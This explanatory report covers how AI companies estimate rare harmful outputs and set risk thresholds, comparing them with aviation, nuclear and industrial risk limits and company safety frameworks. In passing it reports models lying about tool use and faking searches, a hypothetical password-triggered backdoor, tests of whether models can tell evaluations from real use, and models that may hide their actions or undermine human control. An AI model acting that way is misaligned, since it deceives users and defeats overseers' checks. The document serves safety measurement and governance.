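The judge's false positives matter more here than in ordinary sampling. In the example above, a harmless refusal has a weight of about 1, because both models often write refusals. Mistaking one refusal for a harmful answer adds about 1/500 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true probability. People should therefore read the few answers that contribute most to each estimate.

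### The riskiest of n queries

Once a company has measured the risk of many queries, it can estimate the chance that people will send a much riskier one. Let *F*(*r*) be the share of queries whose risk is at most *r*. If queries arrive independently, the chance that all *n* of them are at or below *r* is *F*(*r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

$$P(\text{riskiest of } n \text{ queries exceeds } r) = 1 - F(r)^n$$

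Suppose 1 in 100,000 queries has more than a 1% chance of a harmful answer, so *F*(1%) is 0.99999. The chance of receiving at least one such query is about 1% among 1,000 queries, 10% among 10,000 and 63% among 100,000. Receiving one is practically certain among 1 million. If a company receives 100 million queries a day, such queries would have to be rarer than about 1 in 2 billion to keep the daily chance of receiving one at 5% or less.

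Angell and colleagues tested the formula on 7,725 rewordings of their requests. They estimated *F* from 30% of the rewordings and predicted the riskiest of the other 70% well. Because they split the rewordings at random, nearly every request probably had versions in both groups, so this test was much easier than predicting the risk of requests on new topics.

The formula also fails when no test query exceeds the level, because *F* is then 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. But by the rule of three, finding none above the level in about 2,300 test queries is consistent with up to 0.13% of all queries being above it. At that rate, a set of 5,400 new queries would almost certainly include at least one above the level. To forecast beyond the riskiest query it has tested, a company needs an assumption about the tail, such as Jones and colleagues' straight line. Importance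 sampling complements this method because it can supply better elicitation probabilities for the line.

### Estimating one in a billion

Research on this problem in language models is recent. Wu and Hilton (2024) set it out for the Alignment Research Center in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random text to tiny models with one to four layers and asked how often a particular word would be the model's top choice for the next word. They ran each model about 4 billion times to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100,000. The methods they tested could use only about 65,000 runs.

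One method, importance sampling, searched for inputs that make the model produce the word. The other, extrapolation, learned how the model's internal activity varies on ordinary inputs and extended that pattern to the activity that would produce the word. The best version of extrapolation splits each recorded state into two parts and recombines them in every possible way, turning *n* real samples into *n*² artificial ones. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton still wanted to pursue extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an example of the failure. If a model misbehaves only after a secret password, a search that never finds the password will estimate the probability as zero.

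*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that searches often return zero for the rarest words, while the recombination method tends to overestimate because its two parts aren't really independent. The paper's alternative estimates the chance of failure in stages. If six successive stages each have a 1 in 10 chance given the one before, the failure has a 1 in 1 million chance, and each stage is common enough to measure.

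Other researchers estimate the probability of rare events in whole answers. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce the rare event, then correct for the difference between the copy and the original, as Angell and colleagues do. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the tests that were easiest to check. On the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Yang, Mittal and colleagues also report that the method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores by changing an answer a little at a time, produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

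A trained copy can learn one way of failing and neglect others, in which case most estimates will be too low. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They start many answers, pause them at intervals, duplicate the beginnings that look likely to turn bad, and drop some of the others. Poor guesses about which beginnings will turn bad make the estimate noisier, but weighting the answers to account for the duplicating and dropping keeps it right on average. A company that later changes its definition of a bad answer can also reuse the same samples.

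These methods need the model's probabilities or internal activity, so outsiders can't apply them to most commercial models. Researchers have also checked them at probabilities of 1 in 1 billion only on small models and for simple events, such as the appearance of particular words.

### Forecasts compared with live traffic

All these estimates depend on having the right queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled theirs from recent ChatGPT conversations. They replaced the old model's last response in each conversation with one from the new model, then used an AI grader to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to live traffic. This is the best published test of such forecasts, covering three OpenAI models and about 1.3 million conversations. For the latest model,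 GPT-5.4, the team finalised its forecasts after the release but before looking at the results.

The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
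| Help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The largest errors occurred mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the live system closely enough. With a perfect copy of that system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, according to Williams and colleagues.

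The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, in which a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 of the 13 right. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but a company doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

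Williams and colleagues also measured how much harder replayed conversations are to recognise as tests than conventional tests are. A detector asked to tell tests from real use identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests. It wrongly classed about 5% of real conversations as tests, and it classed replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of that.

Outsiders can make similar estimates from public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the estimates were within about a factor of three of the rates in live traffic. Errors were about 37 times larger for the categories most relevant to tool-using agents, which barely existed when people had those conversations.

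None of this work reaches rates as low as those in the running example. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues could be confident of finding a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 responses, which is nearly 3,000 times a day at 100 million responses a day. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, which would use the methods described above.

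### New queries and repeated attacks

A small error in one measurement can change a long extrapolation a lot. In the example with 1,000 test queries, if the riskiest query's true chance of a bad answer is about three times higher or lower than 1 in 1 million, the forecast changes from three bad answers a day to 16 or 0.5, respectively. The tail also may not have a Gumbel shape, and the ten highest scores are too few to settle that. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts that extrapolated up to about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 queries to 100 million is a hundred-thousandfold extrapolation.

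The queries also change. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the estimated chance of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. In Williams and colleagues' data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed the model's instructions during those weeks.

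Attackers who share a successful query cause a worse problem. In the example, if 1,000 people sent the query that has a 1 in 27 chance of a bad answer, the daily total would rise from three to about 40. The formula for the riskiest of *n* queries also fails when attackers share queries, because it treats each query as an independent draw. A company can partly prepare by making a separate forecast for queries written to defeat its safeguards, but Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

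### From bad answers to real harm

Even a perfect forecast of bad answers isn't a forecast of harm. Most people who get dangerous instructions don't use them, some instructions are wrong, and an attacker might have found the same information elsewhere. For misuse, a rough calculation is

$$\text{harms} = \text{bad answers} \times P(\text{user tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds because of the answer})$$

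Three bad answers a day is about 1,100 a year. If 1 in 1,000 goes to someone who will try to use it, and 1 in 100 of those people succeeds only because of the answer, the company should expect about one harm every 90 years. If both guesses are too low by a factor of ten, it should expect about one a year. As with near misses, longer testing would not narrow that range, so companies have to get these probabilities from experts, studies of attackers or past cases.

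The calculation also leaves out harm from plans that someone splits into harmless-looking questions. One detailed harmful answer may matter more than 1,000 vague ones, so the number of harmful answers can fall while the risk rises.

### Using a forecast to set a threshold

A company can still use a forecast of bad answers to decide whether to release a model. Suppose it again tolerates at most one undetected harmful conversation a day, and its detector catches 90% of harmful conversations. If the forecast is three harmful conversations a day, the detector would miss an average of 0.3, well within the limit. At the top of the forecast range, 16 a day, it would miss 1.6, so the company should delay the release, raise the detector's sensitivity to about 94%, or test more queries. A test of 100,000 queries would cover about half of the forecast risk directly, so much less would depend on extrapolation.

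The same forecast can set the alert threshold. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the likelihood-ratio cut-off is about 3,300 at three bad answers a day, 630 at 16 and 22,000 at 0.5. A company that considers these three rates equally likely should use their mean, which gives a cut-off of about 1,550. The highest forecast is about 30 times the lowest, a modest improvement on the factor of 100 in the running example. The harm assigned to a miss has to be the average harm from one bad answer, including the many that cause none.

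Underestimating the base rate can cost more than overestimating it. With the detector and costs used earlier, assuming a base rate of 1 in 100 million when the truth is 1 in 1 million costs about five times as much as the opposite mistake. Parulekar and Liu found that their own method often did best when underestimates and overestimates were equally bad, but the older recombination method could do better when underestimates were much worse, because it tends to err high. A company that chooses such a method for safety shouldn't then add a large safety margin for the same reason, because it would be correcting for the same risk twice.

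After release, the company can keep measuring elicitation probabilities on live queries, as Jones and colleagues suggest. Suppose it checks 1 million of its 100 million queries a day. According to the forecast in the example, about ten of them should have a risk above 1 in 2,400. If it finds 30, either the queries have become riskier or the forecast was wrong. In either case, the company can tighten its safeguards before anyone receives a bad answer.

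## How do other industries put a number on acceptable risk?

A company with a forecast of harm still needs a limit to compare it with. The limit used so far, one undetected harmful conversation a day, was invented for the example. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works have had to choose real limits, and they mostly started from risks that people already live with. AI companies can borrow the reasoning more easily than the numbers, because the best-known numbers don't cover software errors or deliberate attacks.

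### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in 1 billion flight hours applies separately to each kind of system failure. The figure comes from British regulators' work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident in 10 million hours. But nobody could check an aircraft against that total without analysing every system on board. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal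 share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from a former group of European aviation authorities, describes the figure of 100 as "assumed, arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 1,000 such possible failures, each as frequent as the limit allows, its systems alone would cause a serious accident every million hours, which is the historical rate for all causes combined.

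Less severe failures may happen more often.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Manufacturers must do more than meet the number. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Manufacturers also can't rely on a calculated rate if experience shows that the failure does happen. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under all these rules together have proved acceptably safe, which is evidence for the rules as a whole rather than for the 1 in 1 billion figure.

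An AI company could divide its limit in the same way. Suppose it tolerates one undetected harmful conversation a day and tracks ten equally serious kinds of harm, so each kind's share is 0.1 a day. With a detector that catches 90% of harm, the company exactly meets that share if the harm occurs in 1 in 100 million conversations. If it occurs in 1 in 1 million, the company exceeds the share by a factor of 100. Equal shares would make little sense for harms that differ greatly in severity, such as spam and a pandemic.

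### Estimating a failure nobody has seen

Testing would take too long to confirm a rate of 1 in 1 billion hours, so manufacturers calculate it. They often use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the catastrophe and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of the failures within each combination, then add the results across combinations.

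The FAA's worked example for a 2.5-hour flight includes a combination of one failure that the crew would notice at once and one hidden failure that stays undetected until the next check, up to 1,000 hours later.

| Event | Failure rate per hour | Hours exposed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticeable failure | 1 in 10 million | 2.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| Hidden failure | 4 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 250 |
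| Both on one flight | | | 1 in 1 billion |

Nobody needs to have seen both failures together, because engineers can estimate each rate from records of the individual parts.

The example has seven such combinations. They add up to about 2.2 in 1 billion per flight, or 0.9 in 1 billion per hour, just within the limit. The design still breaks the rules, partly because the hidden failure has a 1 in 250 chance of being present and the rules allow at most 1 in 1,000. This second limit stops a manufacturer from relying on a backup that may have been broken for hundreds of flights.

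Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose an aircraft has two fuel pumps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight. If they fail independently, both fail on 1 in 100 million flights. But if 1% of pump failures come from dirty fuel, which stops both pumps, they fail together on about 1 in 1 million flights, or 100 times as often. Adding a third pump would lower the calculated probability to 1 in 1 trillion, but the actual probability would stay near 1 in 1 million because dirty fuel would stop that pump too.

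Manufacturers therefore have to search separately for shared causes of failure. The FAA lists parts installed close together, outside events such as fires and bird strikes, and shared mistakes in design or maintenance. AI safeguards can also fail from a shared cause. At Anthropic, one setting disabled both the biological-weapons filters on contractor traffic and the logging that could have revealed the problem. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and a review of the logs misses 10% of the attacks that get past the filter. A simple fault tree multiplies the two rates, so 1% of attacks should escape both. If one setting disables both safeguards 2% of the time, the real share is about 3%.

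Aviation regulators leave some failures out of the risk calculation. JAA's definition of outside events excludes sabotage, and FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. JAA also considers it infeasible to estimate how many errors remain in a piece of software. Regulators instead require a more rigorous software development process when a failure would be more severe, which resembles a capability threshold.

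The figure of 1 in 1 billion is a poor precedent for an AI model because the model is software, its failures often depend on what users do, and some users try to make it fail. Fault trees are more useful for the safeguards around the model, whose failure rates a company can partly measure.

### The US nuclear safety goals

Nuclear regulators started from the risk to people living near a plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a committee of expert advisers urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to adopt numerical goals, according to the commission's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The commission tested a set of goals for two years and adopted a final version in 1986.

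Under US nuclear safety goals, the average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident that is at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Accidents killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, and cancer killed about 2 in 1,000, so the goals work out to about 5 in 10 million a year for prompt deaths and 2 in 1 million a year for fatal cancers.

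Checking these goals requires predicting where radiation would spread and whom it would reach. The commission also uses a simpler benchmark, which is that a reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Its advisers wanted the containment building to fail in no more than one in ten of those accidents. If the country had 100 reactors exactly at both limits, it would have core damage about once a century and a failed containment about once every 1,000 years.

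In its 1986 policy, the commission also proposed a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in 1 million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". In 1993, the commission's staff concluded that any definition would make this benchmark several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the commission gave up on defining the term. An AI company's capability threshold is also a substitute for a limit on risk, which is hard to measure. The threshold could be far too strict or far too lax, and the company wouldn't know unless it also estimated the risk.

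The commission uses its goals to judge whether its regulations are adequate, but not to license individual plants, because the risk estimates are too uncertain. The 1983 trial version left out sabotage because the commission saw no basis for measuring the risk.

### British limits and the duty to do better

Britain uses two risk limits, with a duty that applies between them. The Health and Safety Executive set out this approach for nuclear power in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed reactor. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended it to other industries.

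A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable. For workers, who benefit from the job and have some control over the danger, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. Between the limits, operators must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They can stop only when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

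Suppose 1,000 people near a factory each face a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of being killed by it. A new safety system would halve that risk for 20 years, saving 0.1 lives on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. A system that costs £400,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the factory would probably still have to install it, because a cost of twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.

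Koessler and colleagues note that critics call ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution. But ALARP gives a company a reason to keep reducing risk after it has met a limit, which a single limit does not. ALARP is also useful when the base rate is unknown, because a cheap safeguard can be worth adding at every plausible base rate.

### When one accident kills many people

A limit on each person's risk treats 100 accidents that kill one person each the same as one accident that kills 100. Many regulators want to be stricter about the single large accident, so they set a separate limit using an F–N curve. *F* is how often accidents kill at least *N* people, and a typical limit has the form

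$$F(N) \leq \frac{C}{N^a}$$

where *C* sets the overall strictness and *a* sets how quickly the limit tightens as the death toll rises. The table starts both curves at the same point.

| Deaths | Limit per year if *a* = 1 | Limit per year if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
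| 10 million or more | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

With *a* = 1, accidents that kill hundreds may cause about as many deaths in the long run as accidents that kill dozens. With *a* = 2, the larger accidents may cause only about a tenth as many deaths as the smaller ones.

In 1980, the US commission's advisers proposed a milder penalty for large accidents, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for prompt deaths. Used as an exponent, this coefficient makes an accident that kills 1,000 people count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. The final US goals contain no such weighting. Britain instead set a single limit for major industrial sites. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

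Regulators set very different limits on the risk of large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 1 million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Part of the gap may reflect how much activity each limit covers. Even so, an AI company that promised to follow "the practice of other industries" could justify limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

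The bottom row of the table shows another difficulty. Some AI risks involve millions of deaths, and nobody could credibly estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic to be as low as 1 in 10 billion a year. A company that extended an industrial curve that far could never show that it had met the limit.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. They describe three ways to choose the acceptable level of risk: looking at the risks people accept in everyday life, copying another industry, or weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied another industry. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a proper cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

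For harms that already exist, such as cyberattacks, they would limit the absolute increase that AI causes, because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks.

The starting point for measuring that increase matters too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some companies compare a new model with human performance, and others with their own previous model or competitors' models. Total risk can then rise gradually without anyone breaching a limit. If a limit allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the model the company started with.

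*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, proposes a way to connect a risk limit to things a company can measure. It pairs an indicator of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, with an indicator of how well the safeguards work. Once a company has fixed the risk limit and the danger score, it uses a risk model to work out how strong the safeguards must be. If it can't make them that strong, it has to stop development until it can.

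Their example of a limit is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. As an illustration, suppose 20 capable groups try each year, and help from a model with a certain score would give each group a 2% chance of succeeding. Without safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 33%. To bring that down to 10%, the safeguards have to stop about 74% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the next model doubles each group's chance to 4%, the safeguards have to stop about 87%.

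The capability threshold is the score at which the safeguards would have to stop a larger share of attempts than they can. But if 200 groups are trying instead of 20, even the weaker model needs safeguards that stop about 97% of attempts. The company can test its model and safeguards much more easily than it can count those groups.

Also missing is a step that aviation includes, which is dividing up the total risk. If five companies each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 41%. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk society will accept from AI systems, so somebody would have to divide it among companies. A regulator can change how finely it divides a limit. US rocket-launch rules used to set separate limits of 30 in 1 million each for debris, toxic release and blast, but now set a combined limit of 1 in 10,000,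 which is about the same total.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Researchers ask experts to estimate the parts of a risk model that have no failure records. SaferAI has built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks this way. Each model splits an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models playing the role of experts link these quantities to scores on hacking benchmarks. A simulation then combines the estimates and their uncertainty.

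Splitting the problem up lets you see which guess matters most, but it doesn't make the guesses independent. Like the dirty fuel, a mistaken belief about criminals may affect all ten simulated experts if they are copies of one language model, and averaging their answers won't remove the error.

In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% assuming a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to about 0.4% assuming there were also stronger safeguards on models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

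An increase of 1.2 percentage points means one extra epidemic about every 83 years. That is 60 times the frequency Britain allows for an accident that kills 50 people at one industrial site, and the epidemic would kill at least 2,000 times as many people. The comparison is loose because one figure covers the whole world and the other a single site. But it still suggests the risk without better safeguards is far higher than regulators tolerate elsewhere, if the experts are even roughly right.

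It is hard to judge how accurate the experts' estimates are. They varied widely, which the median hides. If five experts answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3%, but the mean, which determines the expected harm, is about 2.3% and depends mostly on the highest estimate. Most of the experts also expected language models to need until at least 2030 to match the virologists, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts may have misjudged the pace of AI and still be right about epidemics, but the apparent mistake is a reason to treat the 1.5% with caution.

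### What the law fixes

The numbers in recent AI laws mostly describe how bad a harm has to be, not how likely it may be. California's SB 53 covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

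Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must decide in advance how they will judge whether each serious risk is acceptable. They must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, allow a safety margin, and not proceed with the model if the risk is unacceptable. They may also use estimates of risk, and each company chooses the level of risk it will accept.

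| Rule | Severity | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | Catastrophic failure | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| British industrial sites | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| EU automated vehicles | One death | 1 in 10 million per hour (indicative) |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None |
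| EU code of practice | Company's tiers | Company's choice |

A severity cut-off determines which risks a company has to deal with, but not when it has done enough about them. One model might have a 1 in 10 chance a year of contributing to 60 deaths, and another a 1 in 10,000 chance. Sixty deaths is above California's cut-off in both cases, and the law sets no probability that would make one model acceptable and the other not. The cut-off also applies to single incidents, so 100 separate incidents with 20 deaths each would fall below it despite killing 2,000 people in total.

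### Objections to numeric limits for AI

Critics of numeric limits worry about false precision. Even in aviation, data on parts are so imprecise that a calculated rate of catastrophic failures can be up to three times the limit and still pass. Estimates of AI risk could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad range instead of a clear line, and recommend margins of safety. But a hundredfold margin might rule out every model, including some that would do far more good than harm.

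A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes that level down. If the range of risk estimates is entirely above or entirely below the limit, the company can decide despite the uncertainty. If the range includes the limit, the company should gather more evidence or add safeguards.

Engineers build fault trees for events that have never happened, so the lack of past AI catastrophes is a smaller problem than it seems. The larger problem is missing data on some of the inputs a fault tree would need, especially how many people want to cause mass harm and how capable they are. Governments know more than companies about these people but less about the companies' models, so each needs the other's information to make a good estimate.

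The risk from attackers is harder to quantify, because an average failure rate no longer describes it once they share a method that works. Aviation and nuclear regulators avoided the problem by leaving sabotage out of their numbers. US nuclear plants must instead be able to repel an attack of a specified strength, however likely it is. An AI company could similarly require its safeguards to withstand, say, 1,000 hours of work by skilled attackers. This would be easier to test than a yearly probability of harm, but it wouldn't show how much risk remained.

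Finally, the companies that would estimate the risk also profit from a low estimate, while other people would suffer most of the harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving separate assessors one step of the risk model each, so that none of them can easily steer the final figure. This helps with the estimate but not with the choice of limit. When the US nuclear goals were being discussed, many industry commenters wanted the limit to be 1% of other risks instead of 0.1%, but the regulator kept the stricter figure. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the limit for AI too, through a democratic process, and that until they do, companies should publish the limits they use and consult the public about them. A regulator could also divide the total acceptable risk among competing companies, which no company can do alone.

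## How do frontier AI companies set capability thresholds?

No regulator has set a maximum acceptable probability for an AI catastrophe, so AI companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept and record their decisions in safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies. Most of these companies describe dangerous capabilities and compare test results with those descriptions. Some frameworks contain numbers, but these measure the size of a harm, the speed of AI research or a score on a test. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic all omit the maximum acceptable probability of harm, which a risk threshold needs.

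### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A company has to turn a harm it fears into something it can test, as OpenAI does in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025 and was still applying the framework's cybersecurity levels in September 2026, when it assessed a model called GPT-6 Astra.

| Step | OpenAI's choice for cyberattacks | What OpenAI has to judge |
|---|---|---|
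| Harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | How much harm is severe |
| Capability | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Whether this ability could lead to the harm |
| Test | Automated hacking tests, then attacks led by experts | Whether the tests resemble real attacks |
| Trigger | A score fixed in advance, followed by a review | How much weight the score deserves |
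| Safeguard | Refusals, monitoring and restricted access | How much protection is enough |

OpenAI's first step is to decide which capabilities to track, and each must meet five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, must be one that people could not have caused with the tools of about 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework therefore excludes harms that build up slowly and can be remedied, however large they are. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria.

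Choosing a test for Astra was difficult. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. These results are much better evidence of Astra's abilities than the perfect score, because a far stronger model could not have scored higher.

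OpenAI calls its trigger scores "indicative thresholds". Reaching one prompts an internal group of company leaders to review the results and consider how reliable the tests are. The group can ask for more evidence before making a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

OpenAI also sets no number for the last step, in which it must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a model at one of its danger levels. In a test of attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low, or how much risk remained once its other safeguards were counted.

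OpenAI wants its capability tests to have high precision and high recall, the two measures used earlier for detectors. Here each case is a whole model, so there are very few cases. Suppose a company has tested 20 models, and the two that were dangerous both triggered the test. A test that catches only 22% of dangerous models would still catch both about 5% of the time, so the company can't rule out recall that low from its own record.

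### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI divides dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" if it creates a new route.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
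| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Does the same for many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack by itself |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

The clearest numeric trigger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is for the Critical level of AI self-improvement. One sign that a model has reached this level is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, such as going from o1 to o3 in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. This number measures the speed of research, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. By the time the company could confirm it, the models would already have been improving at that speed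 for months.

For biology, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline stops risk from rising gradually with each new model. However, OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It may do this only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions help, but two companies could still keep relaxing their safeguards in response to each other.

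OpenAI also defines severe harm with numbers, and they are high. An attack that killed 500 people would fall short of the "thousands" in that definition, though it would be ten times the 50 deaths in California's law. OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal requirements such as the EU's, and warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

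### Google DeepMind's critical levels and early alerts

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses critical capability levels as its main thresholds. A model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

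Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so this wording is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's. But the threshold doesn't include a probability, and it is unclear how to apply it. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The attack would be severe, but the model adds only ten expected deaths a year. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether this model has reached the threshold.

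Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One of them covers models that may be able to hide what they are doing. A model reaches this level when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control, so the burden is on the company to show that the model is safe.

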